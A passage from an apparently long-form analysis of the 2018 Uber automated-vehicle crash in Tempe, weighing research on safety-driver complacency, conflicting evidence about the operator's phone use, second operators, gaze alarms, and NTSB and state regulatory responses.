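In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) tested 48 regular drivers in a moving-base simulator at the University of Leeds. Each made four drives of about nine minutes along a city street at 30 mph, by day and after dark. They drove manually in some and supervised a car that steered and kept its own speed in others. Each drive included six events involving pedestrians or oncoming cars, three of which became hazards. To separate seeing a hazard from acting on it, the researchers tracked where participants looked and when they braked or steered.

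People supervising the car looked at the real hazards about as early as manual drivers did, but acted on them later. They were about one second slower for a pedestrian who crossed from the left or an oncoming car that turned across their path, and about 0.6 seconds slower for a pedestrian who crossed from the right. The last case is the closest to Herzberg's, because British traffic keeps left, so the pedestrian came from the far side of the road. Manual drivers were also more likely to react to pedestrians who walked up to the road and then stopped. They tended to brake or steer as a precaution, while supervisors waited to see what would happen.

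Adding these delays to an ordinary response time of 1.5 seconds gives 2.1 to 2.5 seconds. Counting from the end of the bend on Mill Avenue, a driver who took 2.1 seconds to respond would have stopped about 24 feet short of Herzberg, while one who took 2.5 seconds would have hit her at 7 mph. The real delay could have been longer. Participants in the study by Lee and colleagues were told that the car could not respond to hazards, and they faced an event about once a minute. Vasquez was supervising a car that usually did respond, on a route where she had seldom seen anything go wrong.

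Volvo researchers tested people who had more reason to rely on the car. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, put 106 Volvo employees through three test-track experiments with a car that drove itself very reliably but needed supervision. In two of the experiments, the car followed another vehicle for 30 minutes before that vehicle swerved aside to reveal an inflatable car or a filled rubbish bag in the lane. The test car would not brake for the obstacle, and 21 of the 76 participants (28 per cent) hit it while looking straight at it.

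Sixteen of these people had detailed written instructions and the other 60 had classroom training, and both explained that the car might not react to objects in its lane. The car also reminded them to watch the road if they looked away too much. It travelled at 70 km/h (43 mph) at most, almost the same speed as Uber's car, and the obstacle came fully into view about three seconds, or 60 metres, ahead. The drivers had also glimpsed the obstacle several seconds earlier, before the lead vehicle hid it again.

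Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) analysed the same 76 people again in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*. They found that those who crashed were generally later at every step, from showing surprise to steering and braking, and some never touched the wheel. Of those who crashed, 95 per cent said afterwards that they had expected the car to act, and 77 per cent said they had not realised they needed to act, or had realised too late. Requiring people to keep their hands on the wheel made no difference, which suggests that Uber's rule that operators hover their hands over it would not have helped much. Hovering a foot over the brake could still have saved a little time once an operator had decided to stop.

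These experiments are the best evidence for Green's view, because they show that someone can look at an obstacle and still drive into it. But they also suggest that most people would have avoided Herzberg, because at least seven in ten participants avoided the obstacle with a shorter clear view of it than the 3.9 seconds an operator had on Mill Avenue. Pipkorn and colleagues cite an analysis of the participants' glances in which 70 per cent of those who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road during the preceding half hour. A participant who was looking at the obstacle at the end of the drive had therefore not necessarily supervised the car attentively throughout.

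The comparison is imperfect because the Volvo participants had both advantages and disadvantages. A stationary object in their lane was plainly in the way, whereas Herzberg was in the next lane and might have stopped. They also could not have grown as used to their car in half an hour as Vasquez had in 72 laps. But they were not trained test operators, and catching the car's mistakes was not their job.

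### Waiting for the car to brake

The most likely reason operators react more slowly than ordinary drivers is that they have an extra decision to make. A driver who sees a pedestrian stepping towards her lane knows that the car will not slow down unless she brakes. An operator also has to decide whether the car has detected the pedestrian and is about to respond. The Uber car gave no alert to help with that decision, so the main clue was that it was not slowing down.

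The car's failure to brake would not have been apparent immediately. If the car normally slowed for pedestrians at a comfortable 0.3 g, it would have had to start braking about 216 feet from Herzberg to stop for her, less than half a second after the bend. From then on, an attentive operator could have noticed that the car wasn't slowing, with about two seconds left to start braking in time. That is enough time for someone already suspicious. But a car might also pass safely behind a walking pedestrian by slowing only slightly or later, so the absence of braking would not have been conclusive at first. In the last second and a half, the car did slow a little for its planned right turn, and an operator could have mistaken this for a response to Herzberg.

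Uber's instruction to intervene only when a collision was imminent also gave operators a reason to wait. A cautious operator would have braked when she saw Herzberg walking across the next lane, and would probably have stopped in time. One who took the instruction literally might have waited until Herzberg stepped into the car's lane, about 1.5 seconds before impact. The operator would then have had at most 0.3 seconds to start braking.

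## What the operator was looking at, and why

Vasquez was looking down until about a second before the impact, so she never had to choose between braking and waiting. Uber's inward-facing camera recorded the direction of her gaze throughout the trip, but not what she was looking at. How blame should be divided between her and Uber depends partly on what she was looking at.

### Ten minutes of looking down

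The car spent almost 39 minutes on public roads that night and was moving for 31.5 of them. According to the NTSB, Vasquez spent 34 per cent of the moving time, or 10.7 minutes, looking towards the bottom of the centre console. The distances below assume 45 mph, the speed limit on Mill Avenue.

| Looking down | Time | Distance at 45 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Whole trip, while moving | 10.7 minutes | 8 miles |
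| Longest look, on Mill Avenue one lap before the crash | 26.5 seconds | 1,750 feet |
| Longest look in the last three minutes | 6.9 seconds | 455 feet |
| Last look, from 6 seconds to 1 second before impact | 5 seconds | 330 feet |

Eight miles is too high for the whole trip, because the car often went slower than the limit. The true figure is probably between six and seven miles.

In the three minutes before the crash, the operator looked down 23 times, about once every eight seconds, and only seven of those looks lasted three seconds or more. Someone who looks up that often may well feel she is still watching the road.

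Vasquez's last look down began just before the car's sensors detected Herzberg. If it had lasted half as long, Vasquez would have looked up 3.5 seconds before impact and had about two seconds to start braking in time to stop.

Tempe police got a similar result from the video, though they seem to have measured a shorter part of the trip. Courthouse News reports that they counted almost 7 minutes with her eyes off the road in nearly 22 minutes of driving, or just under a third. They also thought she looked up only half a second before impact. If the 166 glances away that the detective described to the grand jury fell within the same 22 minutes, they lasted about 2.5 seconds on average and came about every eight seconds, the same rate as in the last three minutes.

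### The show and the screen

Police obtained Hulu records showing that Vasquez's account had streamed *The Voice*, an NBC singing contest, for 42 minutes that night, according to Claims Journal (2018). The stream ended at 9:59 p.m., a minute after the crash. According to the police report, as quoted by Fortune (2018), she seemed at times to smirk or laugh while looking down.

The records establish that the show was playing and that she was often looking down, but it is an inference that she was watching it. Video shows her taking a phone out of a backpack in Uber's garage about 15 minutes before the drive and putting it at the bottom of the console, out of the camera's view. NTSB investigators later noticed a slot just below the dashboard tablet that would hold a phone at a good viewing angle, but the video does not show whether she used the slot.

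It was reasonable to infer that the operator was watching the show, but the smiles add little support. Someone only listening to a talent show might also smile, and a singing contest is easier to follow by ear than most television.

In her early statements, Vasquez told police that her personal and work phones were in the car but that she had not been using them, according to Phoenix New Times. She told the NTSB that her personal phone was in her purse, her company phone was on the passenger seat, and she was using the tablet just before the crash. The streaming records contradict her claim that neither phone was in use, and the tablet's log contradicts her claim that she was using it just before the crash.

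Her lawyers gave a different account in a 2021 court motion, according to ABC15's *Defense claims woman falsely charged for Uber crash*. They say she was listening to the show on her personal phone through the car's Bluetooth, and that the phone by her knee was her work phone, on which she was reading company messages.

| Account | Personal phone | Work phone | What she was looking at |
|---|---|---|---|
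| Vasquez, to police | In the car, not in use | In the car, not in use | – |
| Vasquez, to the NTSB | In her purse | On the passenger seat | The tablet |
| Tempe police | By her right knee, streaming | – | *The Voice* |
| NTSB | At the bottom of the console, streaming | – | Her personal phone |
| Vasquez's lawyers | On the passenger seat, playing sound | By her right knee | Work messages |

### Which phone was by her knee

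The lawyers' argument depends on the colours of two phone cases. Police seized two LG phones from Vasquez, and Kratter and Morrison say that her work phone had a black case and her personal phone a shiny gold one. Hulu's records identify the streaming device by its model number, which matches the gold phone. Police extracted the contents of both phones and found the Hulu app on the gold one, while the only media app on the black one was YouTube. Yet the detective noted that the phone she took out at the start of her shift was black. The lawyers add that the video shows her picking up the gold phone after the crash, apparently from the passenger seat, and making calls that appear in that phone's records.

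If this description of the video is right, the phone by her knee was not the one streaming the show, and the police theory is wrong on its central point. Prosecutors had the phones and the video, so they were well placed to dispute the description, but they left the matter for trial. According to Kratter and Morrison, a prosecutor told the judge only that it was the defence's position.

The judge refused to send the case back to the grand jury, and the county attorney's office told ABC15 that the court had already ruled on the complaints from the operator's lawyers. But the motion was about whether prosecutors had presented the case fairly, and a judge can decide that without deciding what was on a screen. Because of the operator's later plea, a jury never decided what was on the screen.

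The timing gives the lawyers some further support. The detective linked the phone to the show partly because the operator took it out at around the time the stream began. According to the NTSB, she took it out at about 9:00 and the stream began at 9:16. That gap fits with her setting out a work phone for her shift, though she could also have put her own phone there and started the show later.

The video might settle this. Someone had to start the stream at 9:16, shortly before the car left Uber's premises, and it was presumably Vasquez. The NTSB says that before reaching the public road she seemed several times to be handling something at the bottom of the console. The police are probably right about the phone if she was doing that at 9:16, and her lawyers probably are if she reached towards the passenger seat instead.

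The main weakness of the lawyers' account is that Vasquez did not give it at the time. It differs from her interview on where both phones were, and it says she was looking at a phone rather than the tablet. If she had been reading messages because Uber required it, she had good reason to say so at once. Shock might explain some of this, and people can be unaware of what they have been doing with a phone, as when the Pittsburgh operator did not remember typing on his. She may also have feared admitting to any phone use, since it was a ground for dismissal under Uber's rules.

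The NTSB named her "personal cell phone" in its probable cause, which it adopted before her lawyers, Kratter and Morrison, had made their argument in court. They say the detective's mistake also tainted the Board's report. This is only partly fair, because the Board's staff used streaming records that the police had obtained but measured her glances themselves. If the lawyers are right, the Board blamed the wrong phone, but its finding that she was not watching the road still stands.

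### Whether she was reading work messages

The black phone's position by the operator's knee does not show what she was doing with it. Kratter and Morrison say that Uber communicated with its operators through Slack, a workplace messaging app, and required them to monitor it continually and reply promptly. Operators who failed to do so risked a reprimand and eventually dismissal. Green accepts this and writes that she was performing a task the test protocol required, but he seems to be relying on her side's account.

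Some indirect evidence supports this. The co-pilot used to communicate with the base, and somebody presumably had to take that over. The NTSB's operations report records that Uber's internal review after the crash recommended clear guidelines on using personal devices in the cars, for "personal and work-related scenarios", which suggests that at least some operators used their phones for work.

On the other hand, the list of operators' duties in the same report does not mention Slack. According to the posters in Tempe, phone use was "not allowed in the left seat". The policy's exception for mounted, hands-free devices might cover reading a message but not typing a reply. If managers also punished operators for replying slowly, Uber was requiring what its own rules forbade. This is possible in a company that wrote rules and did not follow up on them, but the lawyers' account of the phones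 does not cite a written instruction to reply.

It also does not cite a single message that she read or answered that night. The lawyers say they believe the software police used in 2018 could not detect Slack messages on a phone. But Slack also stores messages on its own servers, so Uber should have been able to produce them. Comparing the times messages arrived with the times she looked down would be a good test of the story. If most of her longer looks began just after a message came in, the story would be hard to doubt.

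The pattern of her glances does not show whether she was reading Slack or watching a show. With a glance of a second or two every eight seconds, she could have been checking for new messages, or following a show mostly by ear and looking when something interesting happened. The 26.5-second look is long for one chat message, but not for several in a row. Even if Uber did require her to keep up with Slack, it is hard to see why she had to read it on Mill Avenue, when she could have done so during the seven and a half minutes of the trip that the car was stopped in traffic.

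Uber's share of the blame depends heavily on whether the company gave the only person watching the road a second task that took her eyes off it, as the lawyers say, or she chose to watch television. If the lawyers are right, her situation would resemble the laboratory experiments on complacency, in which people missed the machine's failures while busy with other work they had been assigned.

### Complacency or misconduct

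The NTSB described the operator's distraction as both "deliberate" and "a typical effect of automation complacency". These descriptions are compatible, since a person can decide to watch a show because months of uneventful driving have convinced her that the car will be fine. Complacency would then explain the decision, but the decision would still be misconduct under the phone ban.

The descriptions differ in what they imply about blame. Someone whose attention drifts may not notice it, and it makes little sense to blame her for failing to correct something she was unaware of. Someone who sets up a phone before the drive knows what she is doing, which suggests a planned breach if she meant to watch it. But a habit formed over months could look the same on the night of the crash, and by March the operator might have been setting up her phone automatically.

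To tell whether the operator had always been willing to watch television at work or had become complacent because the car was reliable, one would need to know what she did on earlier shifts. If she had always been willing, she would likely have watched television from her first weeks alone in the car, however it behaved, and as much on new routes as on the familiar loop. If she had become complacent, she would likely have watched the road closely at first and less as the uneventful hours added up. She would also likely have been more careful for a while after the car made a mistake.

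Footage from Uber's camera would have been the best source for comparing Vasquez's behaviour in manual and autonomous mode. According to the NTSB, she had driven the test cars manually for 82 hours, in addition to her hours in autonomous mode. If she looked at her phone as much in both modes, automation would have little to do with her distraction. The loop accounted for only 18 per cent of her driving hours, so the footage could also have shown whether she behaved differently on other routes.

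Her streaming history would be an easier test. A list of every time her account played something during a shift since October 2017 would show when the practice began, whether it grew, and whether 18 March was unusual. It could not show whether she was watching or listening.

The crash trip offers a small test of the theory of complacency. The operator's 26.5-second look down came about four minutes before the alarm that made her take over, the only one of the night. If she looked down less in the minutes after the alarm, she was responding to how the car behaved, as the theory predicts. Any such effect had evidently worn off by the last three minutes of the trip.

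Even without those records, it is much more likely that she looked down like this often than that she rarely did. The car's dangerous mistakes were rare and had nothing to do with whether she was looking. If she had looked down on only one night in several dozen, it would have been a remarkable coincidence for the car to fail on that night. We still can't tell how the habit began, because someone who had ignored the phone ban from the start would have had the same habit by March.

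Vasquez's lawyers, Kratter and Morrison, give another reason she might have relied on the car too much. They say that operators used to switch off Volvo's City Safety system before leaving the garage, but after a series of minor collisions there, Uber told them that the system now stayed on all the time. In fact, it still shut off whenever the automated driving system was engaged. If the lawyers' account is true, Vasquez may have believed that the Volvo would brake for a pedestrian even if Uber's software did not, and her complacency would be partly Uber's doing. Her lawyers had an interest in making this claim, but other operators in Tempe could easily have confirmed or denied it.

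The Board went further than its evidence about Vasquez when it used the word "typical." It had good research showing that people monitor reliable machines badly and a detailed record of one trip, but no record of her attention declining as she came to trust the car.

### The eighteen operators

There is some evidence on how typical phone use was among operators. Uber caught 18 of them breaking its phone rule in about ten months, which is too many to put down to one or two careless people. By the time Vasquez set off on her last drive, Uber knew that some operators used phones at the wheel.

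Uber's code called for dismissal, but nine of the 18 kept their jobs after further training. Some of the cases may have been minor, or managers may have seen phone use as a lapse that training could correct. The latter view is closer to the Board's view of Vasquez than to the prosecutors'.

The true number of operators who used their phones was almost certainly higher, because managers seldom checked the video unless someone had reported a violation. Operators were most likely to be caught if they were careless in front of colleagues. An operator whom nobody reported could use a phone every night without appearing in the figures, as Vasquez may have done.

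For the same reason, the share of operators who used their phones cannot be calculated without knowing how many operators managers checked on video. Uber could not supply that number because it recorded only the violations it found. Eighteen violations would mean that half were using phones if managers had checked 36 people, but only a small share if they had checked several hundred. Dividing 18 by the 254 operators in Tempe gives 7 per cent, but this is not even a reliable minimum for Tempe, because the NTSB does not say how many of the 18 worked there, and Uber also tested cars in other cities. The 254 is also a headcount from March 2018, whereas the 18 cases are spread over a period in which people joined and left.

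Even a reliable figure for how often operators used their phones would not show that automation was to blame, because people also use phones in ordinary cars. Reports of operators falling asleep would be stronger evidence, since hardly anyone plans to sleep at the wheel. According to Kratter and Morrison, the Uber manager who called the Tempe detective said some operators had fallen asleep, but their motion does not give a number.

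Managers could also miss phone use in the videos they checked. The footage of Vasquez's last drive shows her looking down repeatedly, but the phone was out of the camera's view.

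## Whether a second operator or live monitoring would have helped

A colleague in the passenger seat would have had a better view of the phone than the camera did, because the bottom of the centre console lies between the two front seats. That colleague could have seen a lit screen there and would probably have heard the singing contest playing on it. A second person or a live alarm would probably have stopped Vasquez from spending a third of the drive looking down. If she had looked down anyway, neither would have reliably saved Herzberg in the last six seconds.

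### What a colleague with a laptop could do

Until autumn 2017, the second operator followed the car's path on a laptop and made notes. The NTSB counted that person as a means of "detecting a potentially hazardous situation and acting to prevent a crash". But the operator could not watch the road while typing notes, or reach the brake pedal from the passenger seat. The red knob on the console may have been within reach, but pushing it only returned the car to manual driving, so the second operator could do little in an emergency except warn the driver.

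If Vasquez had needed half a second to look up after a shout and then 1.7 seconds to brake, as she did on the night, she would have stopped in time only if the shout came no later than about 0.3 seconds after the end of the bend. This calculation uses the same braking assumptions as for an attentive operator. A colleague who spotted Herzberg when the radar did, 1.7 seconds before the end of the bend, would have had almost two seconds to call out. A second operator would therefore have saved Herzberg only if they were already watching the road and spotted her early, and someone glancing up from a laptop would probably have been too late.

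The pairs' routine, in which the driver called out hazards for the colleague to check on the laptop, might have helped more. It kept the driver talking about the road, so the colleague could have noticed, without looking up, if the driver went quiet while looking at a phone. It might also have helped an attentive driver who was waiting to see whether the car would brake, because the colleague could say whether the software had registered a pedestrian. However, the routine would not have alerted anyone to Herzberg unless the driver saw her first. Wired also describes it as how the pairs worked "ideally", so they may not have kept to it after many laps.

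Second operators also used to talk to the base, which left the driver with less to do. If Vasquez was reading work messages, as her lawyers say, a colleague might have handled them while she watched the road. The lighter workload would have made no difference if she was watching *The Voice*.

A second operator might also have relieved boredom. A few operators told Wired that they had to get used to spending hours on repetitive loops with nobody to talk to. Conversation can keep a bored person alert, though it can also distract, and a colleague can talk while looking at a laptop. But Vasquez may not have missed conversation. According to Wired, she liked to work nights alone, and a job with only a few interactions suited her.

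A second operator could have deterred phone use just by being in the car. The NTSB called the second operator "a reminder of the vehicle operator's responsibilities", which seems to understate the effect of a colleague sitting within arm's reach. Vasquez could not have streamed television for 42 minutes unless that colleague agreed to say nothing. Uber urged its operators to report one another, and a supervisor told Wired that nearly all of them wanted to protect the programme. Friends might still have covered for each other, and two bored operators could have watched the show together, but both would have had to go along with breaking the rule.

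### Caplinger and Beltran

The direct testimony on this point comes from two operators whom Uber dismissed for using their phones. Adam Caplinger, in Pittsburgh, took a photograph at a red light on his first day alone in the car and reported himself. Managers checked the video, found that he had kept typing after the car started moving, and told him they had to set an example. Flavio Beltran, in Tempe, had covered thousands of miles in autonomous mode by early 2018, when an operator in a passing car looked over at him while he was photographing a plane's contrail.

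Both men told Wired that company policy was partly to blame and that they would never have taken the pictures with a second person in the car. But they had lost jobs they valued, their account shifts some of the fault to Uber, and nobody can check what they would have done.

Still, neither seemed to be mainly looking for an excuse. Caplinger turned himself in and told Wired that he had looked at his phone far more than he realised. Beltran said he understood why Uber had fired him, because the phone ban was "our one major rule".

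The most useful detail in Caplinger's account is that he lapsed on his first day alone. The absence of a witness can explain that, but months of solitary boredom cannot. He may already have come to trust the car while working beside a colleague, and one man's first day is a very small sample. But if he is right about himself, the colleague's presence had kept him from lapsing even when the car gave him no reason to worry.

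Uber's disciplinary records could properly test whether a second operator deterred phone use. Uber found 18 violations of its phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018, before and after it switched to one operator, but the NTSB gives only the total. If most came after the switch, that would be good evidence of deterrence, because Uber would have been catching a smaller share of violations without a colleague in the car to report them. An even split would be harder to interpret.

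Vasquez's distraction lasted far longer than the few seconds needed to take a photograph. An operator who would be embarrassed to take a picture in front of a colleague would presumably be more embarrassed to watch a television programme. A colleague's presence would have been a weaker deterrent if, as her lawyers said, she was reading messages that Uber had told her to read, because the colleague would have had no reason to object.

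### Whether two people monitor automation better than one

The experimental research is less encouraging. In one experiment described in Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, 80 students flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer. They kept a target centred with a joystick while watching gauges and a map for events that required them to press a button. Half had a mostly reliable automated aid that announced these events but missed six of them. Those students overlooked an average of 2.44 of the six, while students without the aid overlooked 0.18.

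Skitka then tested whether a second person would fix this by comparing 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. In each pair, the pilot handled the joystick and buttons, while the co-pilot shared responsibility for watching the display and had a sheet of 75 multiplication problems to work through. The co-pilot is a reasonable stand-in for Uber's second operator, who was also supposed to help while busy with another task.

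On average, the crews missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events. Having a second person made no statistically significant difference to the number missed or to how often people followed a wrong instruction from the aid. Following wrong instructions has little bearing on Tempe, where the car failed to give a warning.

The co-pilots may have provided a modest benefit even though the experiment found no significant difference. If pairs had really missed half an event fewer than people working alone, the experiment would probably have failed to detect it. A large benefit looks unlikely. If two people each missed about 31 per cent of events, independently of each other, both would miss the same event only about 10 per cent of the time, and the average number of missed events would fall from 1.85 to about 0.6. Judging by the spread of the scores, the experiment was large enough to detect an improvement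 of that size, so adding a second person does not appear to reduce misses that much.

The students were also novices. A companion experiment at NASA's Ames Research Center used pilots, and they too made these errors when working in pairs. It had no comparable group of pilots working alone, so it does not show whether pairing reduced the errors.

One likely reason is social loafing, the tendency to put in less effort when others share the task. Skitka cites an earlier study in which groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people working alone when spotting brief flashes on a screen. The presence of others can also improve performance, especially on familiar tasks, so it is unclear from theory alone which effect would be stronger in a car.

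*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two experiments designed to separate the effect of loafing from the benefit of a second monitor. Participants did several tasks at once, including cross-checking an automated system, either alone or with a partner. Loafing could cancel the expected gain from having two people. But when participants expected feedback on their own performance, they monitored about as well as people working alone, and the pairs then did better.

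This suggests that a second operator and a camera help more together than separately. If both operators know that a manager will see how closely each of them watched, neither can leave the watching to the other. Before the crash, Uber had the camera but seldom looked at the video, so even when it put two people in each car, they got little of the feedback that made pairs effective in the laboratory.

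Uber's original pairs had less opportunity for loafing than participants in these experiments, because their duties barely overlapped. The driver watched the road and the colleague watched the laptop, so the driver could not easily assume that someone else was looking out for pedestrians. This division of labour also meant that the colleague did less to help spot hazards on the road.

None of these experiments tested whether a colleague deters misconduct. The students had no phones to hide and had not spent months on uneventful laps. The research therefore weakens the case for a second operator as a lookout, which was already weak if that person was working on a laptop, but it barely affects the case for one as a witness whose presence discourages misconduct. Five days before the crash, the operations manager Robbie Miller urged Uber to restore the second operator in both roles.

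### Uber's alarm

When Uber returned to public roads in December 2018, it put two people in every car again and changed their title to "mission specialist". The one in the driver's seat had only to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The one in the passenger seat handled the tablet and also helped monitor the road and the automated driving system. The old job description had not explicitly required that person to watch the road.

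Uber also fitted a fleet-management camera system made by Nauto, with one camera facing the person in the driver's seat. If that person looked away from the road for several seconds, the system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor, who reviewed the video and decided whether to act. Uber told investigators that it used the system for coaching. Only the chime could help during an emergency, because the supervisor reviewed the video afterwards.

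The alarm and the second operator worked better together. A lone operator sometimes had to look away from the road to glance at a tablet. Once the second operator took over the tablet, the driver had little reason to look away for long, so a supervisor could treat nearly every alarm as a lapse.

Whether the chime would have saved Herzberg depends on how long "several seconds" means. Vasquez's last look down began about six seconds before impact. The table uses the same assumptions as before: she would have taken half a second to look up and 1.7 seconds to brake, and she would have braked as hard as the car allowed.

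| Time looking away before the chime | Chime sounds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 4 seconds before impact | Stops about 25 feet short |
| 3 seconds | 3 seconds before impact | Hits Herzberg at a little over 30 mph |
| 4 seconds | 2 seconds before impact | Reaches Herzberg before braking begins |

If the operator had reacted faster, braking 1.5 seconds after the three-second chime, the car would have stopped just short of Herzberg. But the chime would have signaled only that she had been looking away, not that anyone was in the road, so she would still have had to find Herzberg and work out what was happening. The alarm is an unreliable last-second safeguard because its success depends on its settings.

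Live monitoring would have been far more useful earlier than in the moments before the crash. Seven of Vasquez's looks down in the last three minutes lasted three seconds or more. At that rate, an alarm set to three seconds would have sounded about 70 times during the half hour or so that the car was moving, and her supervisor would have had dozens of reports by the end of the shift. If she had behaved like this on earlier nights, Uber would have had to retrain her, dismiss her or ignore the alarms long before March.

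In 2017, the year before Herzberg died, the NTSB responded to the Williston crash by asking six makers of cars with driver-assistance systems to develop better ways to sense whether a driver was engaged and to alert drivers who were not. The recommendation did not cover Uber, but Uber's cars had much the same shortcoming.

An alarm that times each look away from the road separately also misses short ones. Set to three seconds, it would have missed most of Vasquez's looks in the last three minutes. An operator who learned the threshold could look down for two seconds, up for two seconds and down again, and spend half the drive on a phone without setting it off. An alarm that added up the time spent looking away over a minute or so would catch this. Uber's description of the system mentions only looking away for several seconds.

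More fundamentally, a camera can measure where drivers are looking but not what they are thinking. A gaze alarm would not have helped the people in the Volvo test-track experiments who drove into an obstacle while looking straight at it, because they were already looking where the alarm is meant to direct them.

That objection matters less for Vasquez than for safety drivers in general, because she was looking at the console, and such a camera detects that. An effective alarm would at least have made her look at the road. She would then probably have avoided Herzberg, though perhaps not if she was waiting for the car to brake.

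Operators might also come to rely on the alarm. Someone who knows a chime will sound after three seconds may feel safer looking away for two. This risk is worth taking seriously because students in Skitka's study noticed much less when an aid announced most events, although that aid alerted them to events on the display, not to their own lapses in attention.

It is hard to judge how well the system worked in Uber's cars. The Board concluded that real-time monitoring and the second operator together begin "to address the oversight deficiencies", but it gave no figures for how often the chime sounded or whether operators looked away less over time. Uber's safety record after the restart would not have helped much either, because in late 2019 the company was testing only on a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh headquarters, at no more than 25 mph.

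Uber also limited operators to four hours in the driver's seat per shift, down from ten, with a compulsory break after two. These limits are a sensible precaution against the vigilance decrement, but Vasquez was well under both when the car hit Herzberg.

### What the NTSB asked for

The Board did not ask anyone to require a second operator or a camera. Its recommendations would have made companies explain how they planned to keep their operators attentive, and made somebody check the plan. On 11 December the NTSB (2019) sent them to four recipients:

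| Recipient | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator | Require a safety self-assessment from every company testing an ADS on public roads, and evaluate whether its safeguards are adequate, including its monitoring of operators |
| Arizona | Require an application with a plan for managing crash risk and operator inattention, and have a group of experts review it before granting a permit |
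| American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators, which represents state and municipal officials | Tell the states about the crash and encourage them to do what the Board had asked of Arizona |
| Uber's self-driving unit | Finish putting its safety management system in place |

This approach lets each company choose its own safeguards, which has some merit given how uncertain the benefits of pairing operators are. But it depends on how closely reviewers examine each plan. In early 2018, Uber could have submitted a plan that looked respectable, with three weeks of training, a phone ban, an inward-facing camera and random checks of the video. A reviewer would have had to ask how often managers checked the video to find the weakness.

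Federal regulators asked for much less at the time. NHTSA invited companies to publish self-assessments but did not evaluate them. Only 16 companies had published one, while 62 held permits to test in California alone. NHTSA's guidance merely encouraged companies "to consider whether it is reasonable and appropriate" to monitor the operator's engagement, which the Board called a weak case for monitoring. SAE International had published slightly firmer industry guidelines in 2015 that covered the training and oversight of test operators, but they were voluntary.

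NHTSA (2020) declined both recommendations for the time being. In a letter of 6 March, its acting administrator, James Owens, wrote that the agency knew of no consensus among developers on how to evaluate such information from a safety perspective. He said that voluntary disclosure was the "best and quickest way" to promote transparency and safety, and that requiring reports would not be appropriate "at this time". The agency would reconsider when there was more agreement. It asked the Board to classify its response as acceptable.

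The argument has some force for software, and the Board itself acknowledged how hard it is to devise a standard measure of whether an ADS can recognise a pedestrian and predict her path. But it is a poor reason not to collect the reports, since an agency can require companies to submit information before everyone agrees on how to grade it. The argument is even weaker for operators, because a regulator can ask whether a car has a camera on the driver, what sets off the alarm and who reads the reports without having to assess machine perception. Owens's letter did not address operator monitoring separately, though the Board had named it in the recommendation.

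### State rules for safety drivers

There was no federal requirement, so the rules for test operators depended on the state. In June 2019, 21 states had no regulations on testing automated vehicles. The NTSB compared three states' rules as of that year.

| State | Permit to test with an operator inside | Rules for operators |
|---|---|---|
| California | Compulsory | Special training; must be driving or actively monitoring the car |
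| Pennsylvania | Voluntary, but all six companies testing there had one | A training plan; must be driving or actively monitoring; measures against fatigue and inattention; above 25 mph, either a second operator or enhanced training |
| Arizona | None | None beyond ordinary traffic law |

Pennsylvania published its guidance in July 2018, and members of the task force that wrote it told investigators that the Tempe crash had significantly influenced them. It is the only one of the three that dealt with the number of people in the car. Because Uber was testing at up to 45 mph, it would have needed either a second operator or a plan for enhanced training. It could have chosen the training and left Vasquez alone in the car. The guidance treats the two as substitutes, but training does not put a second person in the car to notice when the driver stops watching the road.

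When the Board published its report, all the companies in Pennsylvania had two operators in each car, which was more than they had to have. Uber, for example, needed only one at 25 mph. The companies may have done this more out of caution after the death than because of any settled view of what works.

Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash, but in late 2019 any other company could still test in the state as Uber had, with one operator, no application and no plan for keeping that person attentive. The Board criticised the state for not changing this. A permit process might have prompted someone to ask how Uber supervised its lone operators, though California's rules, as the Board describes them, would also have allowed one trained person in the car.

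It is unconfirmed as of 2026 how the Board classifies its recommendations or whether Arizona has tightened its rules for cars with an operator inside. The Board had recommended that Uber finish putting its safety management system in place. Uber expected to do so by 2024, but in December 2020, before the work was complete, it agreed to sell its self-driving unit to Aurora, another developer of automated vehicles.

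## Whether training and pay keep supervisors attentive

People often cite the Tempe crash as proof that training and pay do little to keep supervisors attentive. Uber selected Vasquez, trained her, paid her a decent wage and gave her a bonus, and she still spent a third of her last drive looking down. They conclude that professionals fail just as ordinary drivers do. Pennsylvania made the opposite assumption, that a well-trained person would keep watching the road alone, when it let companies offer enhanced training in place of a second operator.

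### What one crash can show

The crash proves that a professional operator can still be inattentive. It does not show how often professionals are inattentive, because nobody measured the other operators' attention. It also does not show whether they are inattentive less often than untrained drivers, because no untrained drivers supervised the same car on the same loop.

Crashes also overrepresent inattentive operators. Suppose one operator in twenty spends a third of the time looking down and the rest hardly look away at all. Almost every crash that an attentive person would have prevented would then involve one of the inattentive operators, and someone who saw only the crashes would think the whole workforce was like that. The video of Vasquez therefore can't show whether such inattention was common or rare among operators.

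The safety driver's lapse resembles those of ordinary motorists. The NTSB had already found overreliance on driver assistance in the Williston and Culver City crashes, and Wired mentions Tesla drivers asleep on highways and a fatal crash in California in which the driver had a strategy game active on his phone. These cases show that trained and untrained people can fail in the same way, but not whether they fail equally often.

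It is also hard to call Vasquez an expert. She had supervised the car in autonomous mode for 152 hours, which is less than four working weeks. The NTSB was satisfied that she knew how the system worked and had enough driving experience, but she had far less experience than an airline captain.

### Experts, practice and instruction

Laboratory research is better evidence about experts. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found complacency in both experts and novices and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. The review also concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, the related tendency to go along with an automated aid instead of checking for oneself.

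The review's finding about complacency concerns practice, meaning more time spent on the same task, so it does not show that training cannot reduce complacency. Parasuraman and Manzey treat complacency and automation bias as overlapping effects of how people divide their attention, so the distinction between the two is not sharp. They also found that complacency arises when other tasks compete with the monitoring. The experts who became complacent had other work to do, so the finding does not show that an expert with nothing else to do will look away.

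Practice would fail to prevent complacency because people practicing with a reliable machine mostly watch it succeed, which is how they become complacent. Training people on failures seems more promising. In laboratory studies, people who encountered a few rare failures during training checked an automated aid more carefully afterwards, though this did not eliminate complacency.

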